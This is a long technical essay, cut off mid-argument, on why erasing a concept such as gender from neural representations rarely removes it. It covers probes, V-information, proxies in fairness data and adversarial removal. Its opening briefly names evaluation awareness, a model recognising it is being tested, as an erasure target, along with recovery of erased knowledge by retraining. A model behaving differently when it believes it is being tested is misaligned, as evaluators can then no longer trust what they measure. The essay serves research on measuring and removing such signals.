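# Why erasing a concept from model representations rarely removes it

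## What it means to remove a concept

Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one piece of information from the numbers a neural network computes while leaving everything else in place. The concept might be a person's gender, the grammatical role of a word, or a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers have worked on the problem for about a decade, mostly on text, and several of their procedures succeed in a precise but limited sense. After most of these procedures, someone can still find the concept by looking for it in a different way or at a later point in the network.

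People want erasure for different reasons. An employer who sorts job applications by machine may want a classifier that ignores gender, and the law may require one. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, erase a concept to see what changes when the model runs without it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located and deleted the part of the representation that carried a linguistic feature, then measured how much the model's performance changed. Privacy is another motive. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) rebuilt users' exact words from a model's internal vectors, so a company that stores such vectors is in effect storing the text. In AI safety, the targets include hazardous knowledge and evaluation awareness,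 which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Evaluators want to remove that recognition to see how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real.

These groups need "removed" to mean different things. A fairness team may be satisfied if one particular classifier can't detect gender, while a safety team has to consider a determined attacker who has a copy of the model and a few hours to try to recover the concept.

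### A biography as a point in space

Much of the research on erasure uses *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence. They took a binary gender label from the pronouns, a simplification they acknowledge. Occupation is the task label, which a system should still predict after erasure, and gender is the concept to remove.

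Suppose a language model processes the sentence "She trained in Leeds and has run a cardiac ward since 2009." The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in a small model. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it. A token's representation at a given layer is its list at that layer. To represent the whole text, researchers often average the tokens' lists or use a single one.

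In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, give the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

new vector = old vector + attention(old vector) + MLP(old vector + attention(old vector))

In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called the MLP processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Since later layers also add to the sum, they can put back information that was deleted at an earlier layer.

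A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. If v is a vector of length one in that space, the product v·h measures how far a representation h lies along v. Subtracting (v·h)v from h deletes this direction, setting the value along v to zero and leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. If women's biographies tend to lie at one end of v and men's at the other, v is a candidate for "the gender direction". According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store many concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. They also warn that finding one direction that controls a behaviour, such as refusing requests, does not show that the behaviour has no other representation.

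To find out whether gender is present in the vectors, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from frozen representations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and compares it with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect combinations that no weighted sum captures. Leakage is the amount by which a probe's accuracy still exceeds chance after removal. If 70 per cent of the biographies describe men, chance is 70 per cent, because a probe that has learned nothing can reach that accuracy by always answering "man". The task can also limit how far removal lowers a probe's accuracy. Occupation alone predicts gender in the biographies with 62 per cent accuracy, according to *TaCo* (2023), so a good gender probe will reach at least 62 per cent on any representation that fully preserves occupation.

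Many papers report AUROC, partly because of the trouble with accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random biography of a woman a higher score for "woman" than a random biography of a man. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the balance of the dataset, and it uses only the order of the scores, not their absolute size.

### Four claims in one word

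A statement that someone has removed gender from a model can mean any of the following.

1. Deletion: the explicit attribute is gone. Someone has struck the names, pronouns and titles from the text.
2. Guardedness: no probe of a stated class predicts the concept from the representation better than a constant guess.
3. Disuse: the model's output no longer depends on the concept.
4. Resistance to relearning: a short retraining, or some other small change to the model, does not bring the concept back.

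It is tempting to read this as a ladder on which each rung carries you to the next. It isn't one.

Deleting explicit gender words does not give guardedness, because the remaining words can still reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each subject's first name and eleven gendered words, including "he", "she", "mrs" and "ms". They then built a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that a probe could not use the fact that most surgeons in the data are men. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the text still identified gender 65.5 per cent of the time, and a recurrent neural network did so 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

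A model can also still use a concept that is guarded against linear probes, as a toy example shows. Four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, with women's biographies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average position of both groups is (0, 0). A logistic regression, the standard linear probe, can only guess at gender from these points, because its best weights are zero. But a classifier trained on the same points to predict four occupations, one at each corner, identifies the corner, and the corner fully reveals gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses this construction to challenge an assumption in earlier work, including some of Ravfogel's own, that a final linear layer cannot recover what linear erasure has removed. The assumption fails because the classifier's last step, picking the largest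 of several scores, is not linear.

In trained networks, too, the information a probe can decode may differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in an image. It tested them by patching tokens, which means replacing a token's representation with one from a different input and observing the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well, but patching did not change the prediction.

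A probe can therefore find a concept that the model does not use, so erasing what the probe finds may barely change the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's representation into many small features. It ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features. Part of the explanation is that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)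 points out, and accuracy alone does not show which of those directions the model relies on, if any.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied the step from disuse of a concept to resistance to relearning it, in a network small enough to inspect by hand. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B but keep reporting the rest. Afterwards B's output was close to zero and separated inputs with B from inputs without it about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.505. They then restored only the bias, a constant that the network adds to B's score before the output. The AUROC rose to 0.815, and with a threshold that gave about one per cent false alarms, the output caught 35.5 per cent of the inputs that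 contained B.

The output unit turns every negative score into zero. Training had pushed the bias so low that nearly all scores were negative, so the output was nearly always zero even though B still raised the underlying score.

This experiment is limited evidence, because the network had only 16 inputs and the researchers had frozen the part that forms the representation, so the information was bound to survive. When they let that part learn too, at the full rate, restoring the bias achieved nothing (0.501), and a linear probe on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Even then, more flexible predictors found traces of B. Two networks can therefore both stop reporting a concept, even though changing a single number would make one of them report it again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) finds a similar problem in language models, where retraining can recover knowledge that existing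 methods had erased. The paper's remedy, which also edits the vectors the model assigns to tokens at the very start, reduces the regained accuracy by up to 33 per cent when added to those methods. This is a real improvement, but much of the knowledge can still return.

### Why "no information remains" is almost never true

A stronger claim than any of the four is that, after erasure, the representation contains no information about gender at all. Taken literally, this is nearly always false, though it sounds like the claim everybody wants. The reason has little to do with neural networks.

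If 50,000 biographies have distinct representations in 768 dimensions and we delete one direction, two points merge only if they differed only along that direction. We would not expect any of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs to meet that condition, so the 50,000 points remain distinct. A table that lists each vector after erasure with its gender label therefore recovers every label without error. The same is true after deleting a hundred directions. Even projecting all the points onto a single line will in general leave them distinct, up to the computer's rounding.

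The obvious objection is that such a table has merely memorised its entries and is useless for biography number 50,001. That is right as far as it goes. But someone who has the model can extend the table at will, by running any candidate text through the model and the erasure step and checking whether the result matches. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the argument in general form. Information theory measures what one variable tells about another by mutual information: the reduction in uncertainty, in bits, for an observer with unlimited computing power. If every sentence gets its own representation, some function leads from the representation back to the sentence. It follows that

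I(Z; representation) = I(Z; sentence)

for any concept Z. The network can neither add information about Z nor lose any. Pimentel and colleagues drew the uncomfortable conclusion that asking how much information a representation holds tells you about language and not about the representation. What differs between representations is how easily one can extract the information, and they left that notion for others to define.

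In 2020 it was a plausible assumption that no two sentences share a representation. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved it for the standard kind of transformer language model. With randomly initialised weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts receive different final vectors with probability one. Two prompts can share a vector only if someone has chosen the weights to make that happen. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, in about five billion comparisons, and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the text from left to right. Given the tokens it has already recovered, it tries candidates for the next one until it finds a token that produces the observed vector. On the small model GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

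The theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens, and the algorithm needs the vectors at every position in the text. If a network is given arbitrary vectors instead, many different inputs can produce the same output, which is why *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only in an input-restricted sense. The proof also applies to models as trained, not to models after someone has projected a direction out of them. For those edited models, we have to rely on the argument about coincidences, which doesn't prove the result for every possible edit, but whose conclusion is hard to avoid in practice.

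Replacing every representation with the same vector removes all information about gender, along with all other information. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses this case to show why the usual definition of perfect erasure is not enough. That definition requires statistical independence, meaning that after erasure the vectors of women's and men's biographies must follow the same distribution, so that the mutual information between vector and gender is zero. In theory, there are better solutions than the constant vector. One maps each group separately onto a common distribution and keeps the differences within each group. But this requires knowing the group of every example without error, and the mathematics assumes that representations fill the space continuously. Texts produce isolated points, so *MUtE* treats them as if they were smoothed into a continuous cloud. A lookup table would still recover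 gender because it would use the original points and ignore the smoothing.

### Information relative to a class of probes

If an observer with unlimited computation can always recover the concept, a useful measure of information must be defined relative to a particular observer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a measure, and most later definitions of erasure build on it. Its motivating example is an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's classical theory, the ciphertext carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would decode it. But the ciphertext carries practically no usable information for anyone who cannot break the cipher.

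Xu and colleagues start from a set V of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all logistic regressions. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the values of the concept Z, either after seeing the representation X or with no input at all. The uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in V has seen X is

H_V(Z | X) = the smallest average of −log f[X](Z) over all f in V.

H_V(Z) is the same quantity for the best predictor that receives no input. The V-information from X to Z is the difference:

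I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

This quantity is how much the representation helps the best predictor of the permitted kind, compared with predicting from the overall proportions alone. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base two. If half the biographies describe women, the uncertainty without input is one bit. If the best logistic regression then has an average loss of 0.85 bits, the representation holds 0.15 bits of gender information for linear probes. In the four-corner example, the same points hold zero bits for logistic regression and one bit for a probe that can multiply the two coordinates.

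Enlarging V never lowers the V-information, as long as V contains every constant guess. When V contains all possible functions, including lookup tables, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. A trained probe gives only a lower bound on V-information, because the same class may contain a better probe. Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow through computation, as when decoding the message makes its content usable. The later layers of a network also perform computation, so linear probes may find a concept at layer 8 that they cannot find at layer 6.

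The lower bound causes trouble when data are scarce. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information BERT, a language model, and plain word vectors carry about parts of speech. In theory BERT's vectors cannot carry less, but in Turkish the estimate for BERT came out 0.13 bits lower because the probe had too few examples to learn from. A large probe that fails after erasure may have failed for the same reason. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that tightens as the sample grows but loosens as the class of predictors V gets richer.

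With this measure in hand, guardedness has an exact definition. Ravfogel and colleagues say that a function h, the erasure step, ε-guards the representation X against the concept Z with respect to V if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε.

A concept has been removed with respect to a set of probes V if no probe in V predicts it more than ε bits better with the erased vectors than without them. *LEACE* (2023) gives a slightly more general definition without the tolerance ε, requiring that the best predictor in V do no better than the best constant prediction under every loss function in a stated set. When V contains only linear probes, this condition is called linear guardedness, and the LEACE method achieves it exactly.

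The definition constrains a probe's loss rather than its accuracy, so a linear classifier can still beat chance on a linearly guarded representation. At the four corners of the square, logistic regression achieves no lower loss than a constant prediction, and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. But a linear classifier that labels only the corner (1, 1) "woman" gets three of the four clusters right, for an accuracy of 75 per cent.

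V must be expressive enough relative to the model before guardedness can show that the model does not use a concept. *LEACE* states this condition, but summaries tend to omit it. If no predictor as powerful as the rest of the network can find gender in the erased vectors, the rest of the network cannot use it either. Linear probes, however, are much weaker than a dozen further transformer layers. A claim like "gender is guarded at layer 6" is therefore incomplete without the class of probes, the tolerance and the data. If the class is wide enough to include the lookup table, deleting a direction will never make gender guarded.

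## Deleting the attribute and leaving its proxies

The simplest way to remove a concept is to delete it from the data before training a model. For example, a bank might drop the gender column from its loan records, or a recruiter might remove the pronouns from biographies. Fairness researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It takes almost no effort, and anyone can check that the column is gone. Using the attribute as an input would be the most obvious form of what US law calls disparate treatment, and a model trained this way can't do that.

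Deleting an attribute's column can leave proxies, which are features or sets of features that are correlated with the attribute and can be used to infer it. The classic case is redlining, in which American lenders used addresses to deny services to racial minorities. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) formalized the problem for automated rules. A rule that refuses credit to one district mentions no protected group, but combined with background knowledge, such as census figures on who lives there, it can amount to a rule about race. They showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough when such knowledge is available. Dwork and colleagues (2012) described the same problem as redundant encoding, meaning that other columns still contain the deleted information.

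Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, trained a logistic regression on the records of 5,278 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested within two years of release. The model received each person's age, sex, number of prior offences, length of stay and the severity of the charge, but not their race. Its average score was still 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for white people. Prior offences seemed to contribute a good deal to the gap, and length of stay only a little. The gap does not show that the model inferred anyone's race, because prior offences might predict rearrest equally well in both groups and simply be more common in one.

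### Predicting the attribute from what is left

US law has a second doctrine for such cases, disparate impact, which is based on outcomes. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, both strongly correlated with race. A common rule of thumb compares selection rates: if the disadvantaged group's rate is 80 per cent of the other group's or less, that is initial evidence of disparate impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned this rule into a test that needs only the data and not the employer's algorithm. The test is to try to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns.

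Suppose an employer accepts 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Now guess each applicant's gender from the decision alone, calling everyone accepted a man and everyone rejected a woman. The guess is wrong for 40 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 45 per cent, where pure guessing gives 50. In general, if the employer accepts a share β of women and sits right at the 0.8 limit, the decisions reveal gender with a balanced error of

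1/2 − β/8.

Decisions based only on the remaining columns can't reveal more about gender than the columns do. If even the best possible predictor of gender from those columns has an error above the threshold for a given acceptance rate of women, no algorithm that accepts women at that rate can break the 80 per cent rule using only those columns.

The argument depends on having the best possible predictor, but Feldman and colleagues ran ordinary classifiers. If those classifiers fail to predict gender, a better one might still succeed, so the test is more convincing when it fails a dataset than when it passes one. Guardedness against linear probes has the same limitation, since a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept.

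### A hundred weak clues

To delete the proxies as well, a data team can rank the remaining columns by how well each predicts the attribute and drop the strongest predictors. This works if a few columns contain most of the information about the attribute, but it barely helps if many columns each contain a little.

Take a population that is half women and half men, and 100 yes-or-no features. Each feature agrees with gender 60 per cent of the time, and among people of the same gender the features are independent of one another. Any one of them is a poor guide. But let all 100 vote, and toss a coin if they tie. The chance that the majority is right is

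P(more than 50 agree) + ½ P(exactly 50 agree) ≈ 0.978,

where the number that agree follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.6. The vote recovers gender about 98 per cent of the time.

Many weak proxies can together reveal a deleted attribute because their evidence multiplies. Each feature that points to "woman" multiplies the odds of "woman" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one that points to "man" divides them by 1.5. If 55 features point to "woman" and 45 to "man", the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times, which gives about 58 to 1.

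Deleting the best predictors barely helps. If the data also held five strong proxies, each right 80 per cent of the time, and a team found and deleted all five, the vote of the remaining weak features would still get gender right 98 per cent of the time. Deleting ten of the weak features as well would lower that to about 97 per cent, and deleting fifty would lower it to 92. With only ten features left, the vote would still be right 73 per cent of the time, and the team would have deleted nearly everything the model needed for its job.

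The example assumes that the features are independent, which makes the vote more accurate than it would be with overlapping features. Real features do overlap, and a postcode and a school district may largely repeat each other. If the 100 features were really ten sets of ten identical copies, the vote would reach only 73 per cent accuracy. The example therefore doesn't predict how much leakage a given dataset will have, but it does show that inspecting columns one at a time can't rule leakage out, since every column may look harmless while the whole set nearly determines the attribute.

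### When deleting one proxy makes things worse

When two proxies work together, removing only one may increase the disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) describes a simulation in which each person has three features with values of 1 or −1. Two of them, X1 and X2, are proxies for the person's group, and the third has the same distribution in both groups. In both groups, the outcome is very likely when X1 and X2 are equal and very unlikely when they differ. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to all three features, then fitted another without X1. Measured discrimination rose from 14.0 per cent to 24.8 per cent.

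The measure compares p₀, the rate of positive predictions in one group, with p₁, the rate in the other:

D = p₀ log(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' predictions. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The paper prints it as a percentage, but it is not a percentage of people.

D rose because the model could no longer compare X1 with X2 and had to rely on X2. X1 and X2 are equal for 75 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other, so a model that has both features treats the groups much alike. But X2 is 1 for only 15 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. With groups of equal size, removing X1 moves the rates of positive predictions from roughly 75 and 80 per cent to roughly 65 and 89 per cent.

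Those rates imply a divergence of less than 1 per cent before the deletion and about 21 per cent after it, so the published starting value of 14.0 is hard to reconcile with the stated set-up. The divergence clearly rose, and the true increase may be larger than the reported one. The example was constructed to make a point, so it is not evidence that deleting proxies usually makes disparities worse. But because it can, the disparity should be measured again after every deletion.

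*Repairing without Retraining* leaves the model unchanged and alters the disadvantaged group's inputs until the predictions match. In the simulation, this reduced the divergence to 0.0 per cent. The method requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made, which is the opposite of unawareness. It can also worsen the model's performance. For a model that predicts income from US census data, it closed a gap of 17.8 percentage points between women's and men's rates of unfavourable predictions, but the model's AUROC among women fell from 0.895 to 0.758.

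### Text and images have no column to delete

In a loan table, gender has its own labelled column, but in text it is spread over the wording, and someone has to decide which words count as the attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven gendered words from biographies, and their better classifier still identified gender 68.2 per cent of the time. That is far below 98 per cent, so the deletion removed some of the information about gender. But weak clues add up, and a majority vote of five independent clues, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be about as accurate as the classifier. The list left in words such as "mother", and a longer list would include words that also describe the job.

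Research on current language models focuses more on how they respond to such cues than on how accurately they can identify a person's group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reviews several studies. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone, and Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of bias grew when the model compared texts in different dialects side by side. Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that a general-purpose language model can't satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because it can infer group membership from its input. One could rewrite the text in standard English before giving it to the model, but Sharma notes that nobody has tested extensively whether this preserves the meaning.

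In medical images, the proxy is hard to identify. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from scans. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and it remained high on data from outside the training sets. The obvious candidates for a proxy predicted race much less well. Body-mass index had an AUROC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks could predict race from every region of the body tested and across the range of fine and coarse detail in the images.

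Weak correlates can add up, as the hundred features did, so a combination of explanations could be responsible even though each one scores low. But the gap between 0.61 and more than 0.9 is large, and it leaves a hospital with nothing specific to delete. The result shows that the scans contain information about race that a diagnostic model could use, but not that a model trained on them does use it.

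### Finding proxies and repairing them

If deleting whole columns is too crude, one can try to remove only the attribute from them. Feldman and colleagues do this by matching ranks. On a test where women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50, a woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average. The repair gives both 625, halfway between their scores. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, and the scores of women and men now have the same distribution, so this column alone no longer reveals gender.

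When there are several columns, the procedure repairs each one separately, so a combination of columns can remain a proxy. In the earlier four-corner example, each coordinate already has the same distribution for both groups, so the repair changes nothing, and the product of the two coordinates still identifies gender in every case.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model instead. They break a model, such as a decision tree, into its intermediate calculations. A calculation counts as proxy use if its result X is strongly associated with the protected attribute Z and also affects the decision. They measure association as

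d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where H is uncertainty in bits. The value is 1 when X and Z determine each other and 0 when they are independent. To measure influence, they replace the result of the calculation with the result for another person, chosen at random, and record how often the decision changes. An analyst sets a threshold for each quantity.

The association has to run in both directions because a rule against using anything that could predict a protected class would forbid most learned models. Given enough inputs, as with the hundred features, Datta and colleagues expect some combination to predict any such class. They want to catch the part of the calculation that stands in for the attribute, and allow a postcode that the model uses for an unrelated purpose.

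Inspecting the program also exposes a trick that an audit of outcomes would miss. A bank could infer race from postcodes and then even out its approval rates by offering loans to people unlikely to want them. The approvals would show no association with race, but the program would still contain the step that infers race.

In their main demonstration, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from census data with the gender column removed. The first question in the tree was about "relationship", a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair algorithm looks for the least damaging simplification that brings the association or the influence below the threshold. It kept the relationship question and replaced a question about years of education, further down one branch, with a constant. This made the relationship question much less influential and the tree's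 predictions less associated with gender. The repaired model still contains a good gender proxy but relies on it less, so in the terms used earlier, the repair moved it towards disuse of the concept but not towards guardedness.

The method needs full access to the model. Datta and colleagues demonstrated it on decision trees and left deep networks to future work. They also acknowledge that it can miss many different weak proxies whose combined effect is strong.

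Sharma's framework goes back to screening single features, with a better screen. Correlation and similar measures average over everybody, so they can miss a feature that is uninformative for most people and very revealing for a few. Sharma looks for the most revealing range of values and flags the feature if the share of group members in that range reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common those values must be among members than among everyone else. Using the same B for every group holds rare and common groups to the same standard of evidence. In one synthetic test, the group made up 20 per cent of the population but 86 per cent of the most revealing tenth of a feature's values. With B set at 19, the threshold is 82.6 per cent, so the test flags the feature even though its correlation with group membership was only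 0.02.

The hundred weak features would all pass. Each has a B of 1.5. At a lenient setting of 3, a feature fails only if women make up 75 per cent of the people with some value of it, and for these features the share reaches only 60 per cent. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers simple proxies, meaning single features, and that several features can each pass but together reveal the group.

Sharma corrects a flagged feature instead of dropping it. A small model uses each person's other features to compute an adjustment, which is added to the flagged one. The training data include group membership, but the finished system doesn't need it. Sharma tried this on Californian census records, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. People recorded as "some other race" made up about 12 per cent of the population and 29 per cent of those with the least education.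 One version of the adjustment cut that second figure to 16 per cent. Deleting education would have lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.0102, and using the adjusted column instead avoided 0.0079 of that loss.

The method makes a good tradeoff if the aim is to pass a test that examines features one at a time, but it does very little to erase race from the data. The adjusted feature is the original plus a function of the other features, and the classifier also receives those other features. A sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore learn the function, subtract it and recover the original feature exactly. Taken together, the data hold as much information about race as before, which may be one reason so little accuracy was lost. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the method.

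### Some proxies are also good predictors

A serious reply to this is that many proxies deserve to stay. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma reports that lenders accept them as legitimate inputs. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Japanese credit records without the gender column and found that its first split, on whether the applicant had a job, was associated with gender. A lender could defend that split as a business necessity. The employer in *Griggs* could not defend its diploma requirement this way, because diplomas had little to do with how well people did the work.

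One way to identify a proxy is to ask why the feature predicts the outcome. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if its predictive power comes entirely from its association with the group. A feature that still separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group would not be a proxy. Sharma objects that this makes the answer depend on the prediction task, so the same column could be a proxy in one model and not in another. That seems to me an accurate description of the problem more than a defect, though it makes screening harder for a company with thousands of columns and many models.

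Datta and colleagues' algorithm finds the proxy and shows where the model uses it, and a person then judges whether that use is acceptable. This judgment doesn't follow from the strength of the correlation. US courts, for example, have not treated a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two are highly correlated.

A strict policy removes more of the useful signal when that signal overlaps more with the protected attribute. Feldman and colleagues applied their full repair to two datasets and measured utility as one minus the balanced error rate. On the census income data, with gender as the protected attribute, utility fell from about 74 per cent to 72. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72 per cent to 50, so the repaired data predicted who was a good credit risk no better than guessing.

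## Training an encoder against an adversary

In principle, adversarial removal can suppress many weak clues to an author's gender at once, even when nobody can list them. A developer trains an encoder, the part of the network that produces the representations, alongside an adversary trained to predict gender from them, and adjusts the encoder so that the adversary fails. The adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, but this turned out to be a poor guide to what the representation still contains.

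### One loss with a minus sign

The encoder h turns a text x into a representation h(x). From that representation, a task classifier c predicts the task label W, say occupation, and the adversary a predicts the concept Z, say gender. Each prediction has a loss L, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The adversary's training minimises its own loss, L(a(h(x)), Z). The encoder and the task classifier minimise

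L(c(h(x)), W) − λ L(a(h(x)), Z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The weight λ sets how much this matters relative to the task.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained all three parts in a single ordinary pass by putting a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary.

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors. The reversal layer passes them to the adversary unchanged.
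2. The task classifier and the adversary make their predictions, and the program computes both losses.
3. Working backwards, the program computes the gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would raise a loss. The task classifier and the adversary each move the other way, to lower their own loss.
4. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ before handing it to the encoder.

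The encoder's weights θ therefore change by

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. Early in training the adversary knows nothing and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. On their schedule it reaches about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

"Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation" used an adversary to make a classifier trained on one sort of image work on another, not to hide information. The "concept" was which collection an image came from. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 57 to 81 per cent when a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits was tested on digits over patches of colour photographs. For adapting a classifier, it hardly matters if some trace of the collection survives, but it matters a great deal when the concept is someone's race.

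### The 2018 test

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) froze the encoder after adversarial training and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the encoder's vectors. Earlier work on text had skipped this check.

Elazar and Goldberg used tweets, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50 per cent for every label. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The concepts to erase were the author's race, gender and age, each reduced to two categories. An automatic method assigned the race labels from location and wording, so they are really labels of dialect.

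On the sentiment task with race as the concept, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data. The probe reached 56.0 per cent on the same tweets and 59.7 per cent on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The other pairs of task and concept showed the same pattern, with the adversary close to 50 per cent each time.

| Task and concept | Probe, no adversary used | Probe, after adversarial training |
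|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A network trained directly to predict race from the tweets was 83.9 per cent accurate, so even the encoders trained without an adversary kept only part of what the text reveals. The adversary removed 8.5 of the remaining 14.5 points above chance for sentiment and race, but only 1.6 of 10.1 for gender. Judged by the adversary's performance, the two cases would have looked equally successful.

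Even an accuracy of 56 per cent on one tweet can be harmful, because weak clues add up across an author's tweets just as they do across columns. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 89 per cent of the time. It would be right somewhat less often with real tweets, because their errors overlap.

The natural response is to build a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried this in three ways:

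- They enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For race on the sentiment task, no larger adversary beat the original. For gender, the largest one cut the probe's accuracy from 58.5 to 55.4 per cent.
- They raised λ. At 3, the probe's accuracy for race went up, to 60.2 per cent. At 5, the sentiment classifier learned nothing at all.
- They used several adversaries at once, each with a different random start. Two did worse than one (57.4 per cent), five did better (54.8), and with ten the main task would not train.

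Combining these measures brought no further gain. Probes trained on 90 per cent of the training set and tested on the rest had an accuracy of between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent, so the information remained even in the data the adversary had worked on. The problem was therefore not simply that the encoder had memorised how to clean its training tweets.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The adversary and the probe had the same architecture and data, so the gap between 49 and 56 per cent can't come from a difference in capacity. They differ in that the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while the probe learns from a fixed one.

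A toy version shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, a for women and −a for men. The adversary multiplies it by a weight b and answers "woman" if the result is positive, so it is right whenever a and b have the same sign. With λ at 1 and no task to learn, a training step with logistic loss changes the two numbers as follows:

a ← a − s·b

b ← b + s·a

Here s is a small positive quantity that depends on the step size and on how badly the adversary is doing. These steps move the point (a, b) around in a circle. The adversary moves b towards the sign of a, the encoder moves a through zero to the other side, and b then follows it. The adversary is right for part of each lap and wrong for the rest. When b passes through zero, the adversary does no better than chance, but a is then farthest from zero. The output hides gender only at the two instants in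 each lap when a is exactly zero. If training stops at almost any other time, a probe can predict gender perfectly once it learns which sign means "woman".

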